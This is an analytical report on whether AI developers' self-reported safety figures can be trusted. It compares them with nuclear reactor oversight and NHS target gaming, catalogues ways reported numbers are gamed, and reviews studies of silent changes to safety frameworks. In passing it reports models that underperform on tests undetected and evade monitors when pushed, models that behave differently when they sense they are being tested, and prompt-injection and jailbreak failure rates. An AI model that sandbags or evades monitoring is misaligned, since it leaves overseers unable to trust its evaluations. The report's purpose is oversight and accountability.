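# Can AI developers' self-reported safety indicators be trusted, and how can they be checked?

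## What AI developers report and which steps they control

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety indicators for their own models. A safety indicator is a figure that should show how safe a system or an organisation is, such as the share of attacks that a model resisted or its score on a test of hacking skill. Most of these figures appear in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its test results and safeguards. System cards began as a voluntary practice, but since 2025 California and New York have passed laws, and the European Union has issued a code of practice, that turn parts of the practice into a duty. Regulators are therefore coming to rely on figures that the developer itself measures, calculates and discloses.

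Self-reporting of this kind is common in other industries. Companies that run nuclear reactors in the United States count their own emergency shutdowns and send the count to the government, and they have done so under much the same system since 2000. It is a useful comparison because it shows which steps a regulator can leave to the company and which it has kept for itself.

### The kinds of figure in a developer's report

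A dangerous-capability score measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 100% for the model on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Such scores have consequences only because the developer compares them with a threshold in its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that Astra, with suitable tools, can find unknown security holes in well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without a human directing each step.

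A safeguard failure rate is the share of attempts that get past a protection. Indirect prompt injections, for example, are malicious instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document for an AI agent to read. Astra withstood 99.79% of them in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from 377 to 21 per 10,000 attempts. This average is a poor guide to how well the model resists a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative. For one set of jailbreak tests, in which an attacker tries to talk the model out of its refusals, OpenAI uses a stricter measure that counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attack in a series.

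Incident counts record what a model did. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model used for comparison. OpenAI's summary of the card gives this ratio but not the two counts. The result depends on what the monitoring could detect and which misbehaviour OpenAI classed as more serious.

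Developers mostly report their security measures as descriptions. OpenAI reports that it encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model), limits who can reach them, and runs monitoring that alerts a person who can stop a job. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on the security of model weights, on sandboxing and on the performance of its monitors. Much of that report consists of judgments expressed in words. For instance, Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and that undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It is much less clear how an inspector would check such judgments than a count of incidents, which they could compare with a log.

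### The Reactor Oversight Process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's reactors. In April 2000 it replaced its assessment system with the Reactor Oversight Process. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes the earlier system as having a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective. The new process divides safety into seven "cornerstones", which include preventing events that challenge safety systems, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and being ready for emergencies. NRC's *Performance Indicators* lists seventeen indicators under these cornerstones, including leakage from the reactor coolant system and unplanned scrams (emergency shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of operation. Each licensee, the company that holds the operating licence, submits its data about 21 days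 after each quarter ends, and NRC inspectors check the submissions. Fixed thresholds determine whether each result is rated green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of concern.

NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a manual chapter, sets out how the agency responds to the results. The NRC combines the indicators with its own inspection findings, which use the same colours, in a table called the Action Matrix. A plant with only green results gets the baseline inspections that every plant gets. A white result brings a supplemental inspection, and a single yellow brings a deeper one plus a meeting between the company's senior managers and the NRC's regional head. Two yellows or one red lead to the broadest inspection, normally a meeting with the commissioners, and possibly an order to shut down. The last column is for plants that the NRC does not allow to operate. If a white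 indicator returns to green before the supplemental inspection is complete, the NRC replaces it with a white finding that stands until the inspectors are satisfied. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of 95 reactors in the best category for 2025 and the other five in the second.

### Who controls each step

A regulator learns about the real state of a system through measurement, calculation and disclosure. A mistake or a convenient choice at any of these steps carries through to the regulator's response. The table shows who controls each step.

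| Step | Nuclear reactor | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Real state | The licensee runs the plant, with at least two resident NRC inspectors on site | The developer trains and runs the model |
| Measurement | The licensee logs events, using definitions common to all plants | The developer picks the tests, runs them and decides how hard to push the model |
| Calculation | The licensee, by a fixed formula | The developer, by a method that it can change between models |
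| Disclosure | The licensee to the NRC every quarter; the NRC publishes the results | The developer, in a document that it writes and can revise |
| Response | The NRC, by the Action Matrix | The developer, by its own safety framework; occasionally a government |

Unplanned scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) are an example from the reactor column. A plant that had two in 8,000 hours of operation reports a rate of 1.75 per 7,000 hours (2 × 7,000 / 8,000). The licensee does the counting and the arithmetic, but it has little room for choice in either and no say in the resulting colour. The NRC's staff describe scram data as objective and generally not open to interpretation. On-site inspectors matter too. In March, the NRC (2026) approved a cut of about 38% in baseline inspection hours but kept the minimum of two resident inspectors per plant.

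An AI developer has far more discretion, starting with measurement. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluation group METR, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found capability thresholds in nine but a commitment to full elicitation in only seven. The other five developers could test weakly and report a low score without breaking any commitment in their frameworks.

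Unlike a reactor, a model may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic published the percentage with little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which readers would need to adjust the other results.

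Calculation methods are also less stable for AI than for reactors. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It also retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. These reasons are sensible, but the changes prevent anyone from drawing a long trend line like the one for reactors, where the average yearly number of indicators worse than green fell by 86% between 2000–2014 and 2015–2024. Even that trend needs careful interpretation, since companies can learn to improve an indicator without improving the plant. The NRC's staff attribute the decline to better performance. Scrams have also roughly halved since the early 2000s, and the yearly number of events that the agency classes as possible accident precursors is down by about 60%, which supports the staff's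 explanation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model, one of them for general use with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A failure rate for one configuration may not hold for the other, so it matters which one a reported figure describes.

Developers can also change their reported results after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, nearly three weeks after launch because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anyone who copied the figures before then copied wrong ones. Anthropic added a list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days of publication. Both companies dated and explained the changes, as they should.

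The two columns differ most in the response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company applied its own Critical threshold and then chose its own remedy, which was to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. Developers can also move the threshold, which a licensee cannot do. Anthropic lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons in the same report that assesses its models, though such updates may well be improvements.

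Governments do sometimes intervene. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. Such an order is very different from a published table that lets everyone look up the consequences of a given result.

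### What the new rules require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours to report a safety incident.

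The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and they report serious incidents. According to the passages METR quotes, signatories must also define risk tiers in measurable terms, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

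These rules mainly affect disclosure. A developer in California must now publish its framework and report serious incidents, and it may face a civil penalty for false statements. Developers still largely control measurement and calculation. For example, the Californian law requires a company to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", but the company still decides what they are.

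### Competition and reputation

Discretion matters more if developers have a reason to use it in their own favour, and the usual argument that they do starts with the burdens a bad result brings. Once OpenAI had determined that Astra might be Critical, it tightened security, paused internal work that did not yet meet the new safeguards, and restricted use of the model inside the company for an initial period. At release it added monitoring that it says takes significant computing power. A rival with an equally capable model and a less strict test would not have had to do any of this, and could have used the time to win customers.

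Suppose that honestly reporting a bad result causes a developer a delay worth *d* and the loss of customers worth *s* to rivals that report nothing similar. If the developer shades the figure instead, it loses something only if outsiders find out, which happens with probability *p* and destroys trust worth *L*. The developer therefore gains from shading whenever *pL* is less than *d* + *s*. Competition strengthens this incentive because *s* is large when rivals are close behind and silent. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the loss of trust has to be more than ten times the gain for honesty to be the better choice. Shading doesn't require anyone to lie, since a team under pressure may stop probing once a score comes in under the threshold.

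There is decent evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some of them cited what competitors might do. The institute also notes in its index that the companies' recent support for a possible slowdown depends on several developers in several countries stopping at once. These findings concern pledges and don't show that any of the four companies made a reported figure look better than it was, but a company that drops a pledge because of its rivals presumably feels the same pressure when it reports results that could put it at a disadvantage.

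*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a legal duty to report the results of safety evaluations could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. A duty that applies to all developers shrinks *s*, defined above, because rivals must publish their bad results too. This works only if rivals report honestly, so the reports still need to be checked.

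The reply to the race argument is that *L* is very large. Developers release new models every few months and deal with the same customers, outside evaluators and officials each time, so one exposed falsehood would cast doubt on every later figure. Business customers also have reasons to care whether a model resists attack, and they can test it. Kolt and colleagues propose a further reward for developers that contribute safety information, which is that only they would receive what the others contribute.

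Some of what developers publish supports the reply. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could underperform on tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors. Customers would have struggled to discover this themselves, so the admission is stronger evidence than an admission of a flaw that users would soon have noticed.

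But the market doesn't seem to reward candour strongly, since companies would probably be more candid if it did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, but gave five of the nine companies a D or worse. A developer's reputation also suffers only if someone discovers the misreporting. Many people attack a popular model after its release, so an inflated claim about jailbreaks will probably be exposed. Very few people could ever learn how hard a company tried to elicit a dangerous capability, or how many incidents it left out of a count. Reputation therefore seems a fair reason to trust figures that outsiders can reproduce, but a weak reason to trust figures that only the developer can produce.

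In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), NRC staff proposed that a white inspection finding should no longer count in the Action Matrix if the licensee had identified the problem itself, to encourage licensees to look for problems and fix them. The staff estimated, from incomplete records, that this would have covered about 20% of white findings over the previous ten years. The NRC's current manual includes the change, and inspectors still review the licensee's own evaluation of the problem. The change applies only to inspection findings, so a white indicator still counts in full, however promptly the licensee reports it.

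## How to recognise the ways a reported number is gamed

Reactor operators and AI developers both have a reason to keep their reported safety figures within set limits. They can do this by making the system safer or by gaming, which means improving the reported figure without improving the safety it is meant to measure. Researchers have studied gaming closely in public services, where governments set numerical targets for hospitals, schools and police forces. Their findings give outsiders a reasonable idea of what to look for in a developer's report.

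### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable relationship to incomes, and in most countries that relationship then broke down more for the chosen measure than for the others. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of how the phrase arose, Goodhart calls his 1975 statement a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation.

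The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a broader law in the same decade. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will corrupt the process it is meant to monitor. For example, some American police departments came under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. Officers could do this by recording complaints only after solving them, which corrupted the indicator. They could also offer burglars lighter punishment for confessing to more burglaries, possibly including some the burglars had not committed, which corrupted the justice process.

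Both laws predict trouble, but an inspector can't learn from them where to find it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the term "Goodhart's law" covers several distinct failures. A useful classification has to separate these failures by the evidence each one leaves.

### Three effects of targets in English health care

From 2001 the English health department rated each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) from zero to three stars, based mostly on a few key targets. It published the ratings, and managers whose organisations got no stars could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared this regime of "targets and terror" with Soviet production planning and looked for three problems that Soviet industry had faced.

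A ratchet effect arises when authorities base next year's target on this year's result. Managers then have a reason to beat the target only slightly, because a large success would raise the next target. A wise Soviet factory director, for example, aimed for 105% of the plan and never 125%. AI developers would have the same incentive if regulators made each company's best published result the minimum for its next model.

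In a threshold effect, results crowd around the target because organisations below it try to reach it, while those above it have a reason to let their performance slip. This is hard to fix together with the ratchet effect. Setting each organisation's target from its own past results reduces the crowding but strengthens the ratchet effect, and setting a single target for everyone does the reverse.

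Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of important work that nobody measures. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients, and probably more, lost their sight over two years.

Bevan and Hood also discuss altered records under output distortion. An inspector does better to distinguish falsified records from neglected work, since falsification can leave evidence in the data and neglect usually doesn't.

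### The eight-minute and four-hour targets

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how the health inspectorate checked the reported times. In accurate records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times lengthen, with no abrupt change at eight minutes. Some services' records had a spike at eight minutes. The inspectors used the trend in calls between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict how many should fall between 8:01 and 9:00, then compared the prediction with the recorded number. In most of the services with a significant jump, the recorded number was outside the 95% prediction interval.

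About a third of services had "corrected" their times in this way. But not every odd pattern meant gaming. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff entered many times by hand and rounded them.

The spike was easy to find, and other problems may have been worse. Each service decided what counted as category A, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Services also started timing responses at different moments. Some allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes, and left rural patients to wait longer.

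Exposure did not always stop the practice. The inspectors had found that Wiltshire's ambulance service was one of the worst offenders. Auditors later discovered that its control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, after at least two changes of leadership.

Emergency departments had a four-hour limit on patients' stays. Official data for 2004/05 put 96% of patients within the limit, but only 77% of patients in a survey said their stay was that short. The 19-point gap was a good reason to look for gaming, though it doesn't measure it, because patients can misjudge how long they waited. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which the government measured performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, which tied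 up ambulances that other patients might need. Some staff met a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

### Evidence that the targets also worked

Much of the reported improvement still seems to have been real. Bevan and Hamblin report that the most dramatic corrections added at most 6% to a service's ambulance results, against improvements of up to 20% since 1999. England met the 75% target on average from 2003. Wales and Scotland, which did not publish rankings or shame poor performers, were below 60% in the mid-2000s. The Welsh government lowered its targets after they were missed, first to 65% and then to 60%.

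Hospital waiting lists followed a similar pattern. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, by the official count, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland and 16% in Wales. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, tested whether the targets caused the difference. They compared the change in England with the change in Scotland over the same years, which removes any trend the two countries shared. They estimated that the policy cut waits of over six months by about 20% and waits of over 12 months by nearly 60%. The size of the effect depended on whether they used published or unpublished data, but England did better either way.

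Their data could not reveal side effects. The health economics research body OHE (2016) reports that a follow-up study found no harm to quality as measured by deaths and readmissions. This is somewhat reassuring, but neither measure would have counted the eye patients who lost their sight.

The NHS's four-hour waiting time target may even have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that it shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, an article from the IFS, a British economic research institute, draws on an earlier version of the same study and estimates that deaths within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%. Both estimates show a fall in deaths, though their sizes look very different.

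Patients' stays can bunch around four hours without anyone falsifying data, because doctors can hurry a patient through at three hours and fifty minutes. The patient may benefit, and Gruber and colleagues used the bunching to estimate these benefits. The inspectors could tell much less from a peak at four hours than from an abrupt drop in ambulance calls one second after eight minutes.

Researchers disagree about how common gaming was in emergency departments. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 English hospital trusts and found large improvements and no evidence of the predicted side effects. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* objects that hospitals game in different ways, so the effects may vanish when researchers pool the data. This objection looks strong, because Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues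 (2019) did find gaming when they closely studied four organisations under New Zealand's six-hour target, in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*. National statistics can therefore show that a target worked on average, but they are a poor way to establish that a particular organisation did not game it.

Bevan and Hamblin conclude from the English record that if an indicator gives nobody a reason to game it, people are unlikely to take it seriously and it will change very little. They therefore want governments to keep up the pressure and build checks into the system from the start. The same probably holds for AI thresholds, which can change a developer's behaviour only if crossing one has negative consequences for the developer.

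### Types of actor and how much checking they need

Bevan and Hood divide the people who provide a service into four types according to their motives. One type, saints, disclose their own failures. For example, St George's, a London hospital, twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplants, and it suspended the work on its own initiative. A regulator of saints mainly needs to give them somewhere to report problems and avoid punishing them for doing so.

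Honest triers don't manipulate data, but they don't volunteer bad news either. The Bristol Royal Infirmary did not try to conceal the very high death rate in its children's heart surgery, yet the problem still grew into a major scandal. A regulator can mostly believe the answers honest triers give, but has to ask them the right questions.

Reactive gamers broadly share the regulator's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. When the government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many local health organisations reportedly stopped booking appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Tight definitions and unpredictable checks against the records should work fairly well on this group, because they remove the opportunity.

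Rational maniacs reject the regulator's goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. An example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998 and apparently could stop when suspicion arose. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known the threshold for raising an alarm, he would have stayed below it. To catch such a person, a regulator needs evidence that the person doesn't control.

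Readers cannot tell from a good figure alone whether an organisation is performing well, neglecting everything the figure doesn't measure, meeting the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or falsifying the data. Honest managers can also turn to gaming when they see others prosper by it. In the studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. Those studies were scattered because nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and note the suspicion that ministers preferred not to look. Goodhart observed that authorities in general like to show that their targets are met and may tolerate manipulation for that reason. An AI regulator that has advertised its thresholds as a success could face the same temptation.

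"Reactive gamer" is probably the right default assumption about an AI developer. Developers have a motive to game their numbers because they compete with each other, and an opportunity because they control the measurement, even if most of their staff sincerely want the models to be safe. This assumption would be too trusting if there were signs of deliberate concealment.

### Five kinds of gaming in AI reports

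The English cases suggest five kinds of gaming that an outsider might find in a developer's report, and a hypothetical developer can illustrate each.

Weak elicitation is the AI version of a threshold effect. Suppose a developer's threshold for biological weapons is 50% on a test of laboratory planning. Its testers allow the model one attempt per question and no search tool, get 47%, and stop. With ten attempts and a search tool, the model would have scored 62%. The inspectors' test for ambulance times doesn't help much here, because an ambulance service answers thousands of calls and a developer releases only a few models a year. A single score just under the threshold is weak evidence of gaming. It is stronger evidence if the testers check for errors only when a score is above the threshold. An outsider can also ask whether the score was still rising with extra attempts or better tools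 when the testers stopped.

A developer can lower a reported number by narrowing the definition of what it counts. Suppose its AI agents exceed their permissions 40 times in each of two quarters. It reports all 40 incidents in the first quarter but only 12 in the second, because it now counts only cases that caused damage and logs the other 28 as "anomalies". Ambulance services had similar discretion when they decided which calls belonged in category A. The signs are a sudden drop that coincides with a new definition, and a rise in a neighbouring category. An honest developer can remove the doubt by recalculating the old figures under the new definition.

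A developer can also publish only its most favourable run. Suppose that attackers get past a safeguard in 2% of attempts, and the developer runs a test of 1,000 attempts ten times. The results would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points (the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), and the lowest of the ten would be around 1.3% on average. Publishing only that result makes the attackers' success rate look about a third lower than it is, even though the number accurately reports a real test. Hospitals used a similar tactic when they cancelled operations during the measured period to improve their results. A result published without the number of runs or a range is reason for suspicion. Stronger evidence of selective reporting is that others who repeat the test nearly always get worse results.

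Training towards the test has a precedent in an American school experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors there were paid according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the children the answers to particular test questions. Similarly, our hypothetical developer trains its model on thousands of variations of a public set of harmful requests. The model then refuses 99% of that set but only 80% of requests for the same things in unfamiliar wording. Training on known attacks is also a legitimate way to make a model safer, but the warning sign is a large gain on one well-known test with little gain on similar ones. The same gap could appear if the model recognises the test, even if nobody trained it to the test.

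The fifth kind is neglect of what isn't measured. Suppose a developer publishes its model's failure rate only for attacks in English. Its safety team works on those attacks and cuts the rate from 4% to 0.2%, while the rate in other languages stays at 10%. An outsider can detect this by comparing the headline figure with related figures that carry no consequences. For example, English ambulance services got much better at reaching category A calls within eight minutes, but made virtually no progress in reaching less urgent calls within the same time, for which they had no target. Where no related figure exists, complaints from users and staff may be the only evidence.

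### Gaming that breaks a rule and gaming that does not

False reporting, where a figure or statement is untrue or materially incomplete, is only one form of gaming. Any of the five kinds can be permissible or false, depending on what the developer has promised and what it tells its readers.

| Kind of gaming | Breaks no reporting rule if the developer | Becomes false reporting if the developer |
|---|---|---|
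| Weak elicitation | has promised no particular effort and describes what it did | claims to have brought out the model's full ability |
| Redefinition | publishes the new definition beside the count | presents the two counts as comparable |
| Most favourable run | states that the figure is the best of ten | presents the figure as typical |
| Training towards the test | discloses the training, and no rule forbids it | claims that the model had never seen similar items |
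| Neglect of the unmeasured | makes no claim about the neglected area | claims to have tested or protected that area |

A regulator can turn some permitted forms of gaming into violations by writing more precise rules. Some of the safety frameworks that METR compared don't commit the developer to full elicitation, so a rule requiring it would prohibit some testing that is now allowed. A fixed definition of an incident would likewise prohibit many of the ways a developer can recount incidents to get a better number. Neglect is much harder to forbid, because the regulator would have to know in advance what the developer was going to neglect.

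Whether a number was falsified is also a poor guide to how much harm was done. The hospital that cancelled eye patients' follow-up appointments may well have reported its waiting times correctly, yet 25 people lost their sight. The ambulance staff who altered response times falsified records, but this improved a service's result by at most 6%. A penalty for false reporting would have applied to the ambulance staff but probably not to the hospital.

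## What the published record of AI developers shows

If most AI developers are reactive gamers, their public record should contain many flattering choices and few outright lies. Outsiders can check this by comparing what a developer promised with what it later did, and what it reported with what others measured. They need to distinguish proven falsehoods from selective reporting and honest revisions. A proven falsehood is a figure or statement that the evidence contradicts. Selective reporting leaves out true information that would change a reader's view. An honest revision is a change to a promise or figure that the developer announces clearly, even if the change is bad for safety.

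### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

A threshold in a safety framework is of little use to outsiders if the developer can change it without telling them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's own account of its changes, such as a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up copy. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who must act, how firmly the developer binds itself, what it will disclose, or what follows from a result.

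For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Some developers only hinted at a change. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it updates its framework, when it had changed a regular review from every six months to at least every twelve. Developers failed to identify 64% of material changes on the strict measure, which counts such hints as failures, and 30% on the lenient measure, which does not.

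| Revision | Material changes | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
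| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | no account | no account |

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu counted mixed changes, which strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, as weakenings. Without them, the share is 70%. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes.

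On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to have mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but to have described the weakenings more vaguely. For instance, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered a model that could substantially speed up AI development, with twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", without a number, and covers only a model that someone has already used to speed up development in this way. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and did not mention this in any of its twelve changelog items.

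The study's main weakness is its coding. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. Zhu, who was testing his or her own hypothesis, wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other human coded the changes. Two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. On whether the developer had announced a change, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The lenient figure is especially uncertain because it was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict figure moved only from 67% to 64%, but it falls to 49% when counting changed sections of a document instead of single commitments. "Between half and two-thirds" is probably a fairer summary than 64%.

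When a developer revises its framework, the old and new versions are usually both public, so a patient reader can find the changes. Anthropic makes this easy by publishing marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but not of the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. It explained that revision in about 14,000 words without identifying two-thirds of the changes. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version label, and two of the replacements contained material changes. California law now requires a developer to justify material changes to its framework, and the EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. These rules do little to make changes easier to find, because a developer can satisfy either one with general statements. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

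### Clauses that depend on rivals' conduct

Some of the revisions made a developer's precautions depend on its competitors, and Zhu quotes or describes such wording in three frameworks. OpenAI's comes closest to letting a developer relax safeguards because a rival has. Since version 2, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on deployment. Under Anthropic's version 3.0, if the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

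Meta also loosened its rule for high-risk models, from no release to release with mitigations, but the wording Zhu quotes has no condition about rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that four companies weakened their pause pledges, but they did not all do so in the same way.

OpenAI listed its clause in its changelog, and Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its unilateral pause. Both revisions were honest, whatever one thinks of their content. Google DeepMind was less open. Its announcement of version 3.0 did not fully identify any of the 17 weakenings that Zhu found.

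There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If an equally dangerous model is already available without safeguards, one company's extra caution protects few people and loses it customers. A softer promise may even lead to more honest reports. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the work of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but his statement is rare confirmation from an insider that a strict threshold gives a company a reason to report a result below it.

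Each AI developer must judge its rivals' safeguards largely from what those rivals publish. If one developer reports weak safeguards, others may weaken theirs, and the first can then cite those changes as a reason to weaken its own further. A misleading report could start this process as easily as an accurate one.

### Scores for keeping promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that most of them had made in 2023. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. Scores averaged 54% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score in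 that area was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores in this study are best read as a measure of how much companies disclose about their promises. A company that kept a promise could still score zero if the researchers didn't find sufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, some signatories largely don't develop models, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. A point doesn't prove that the company kept its promise, because it rests on the company's own account.

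The Future of Life Institute uses expert judgment to grade AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C+ in risk assessment, the area that includes tests for dangerous capabilities and how much effort companies put into eliciting them.

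A regulator can't use these grades to check whether a particular number is right, though they are convenient for comparing companies. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. Some of the indicators also have nothing to do with accuracy, such as the two of the ten for information sharing that reward a company for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

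### How test conditions move a score

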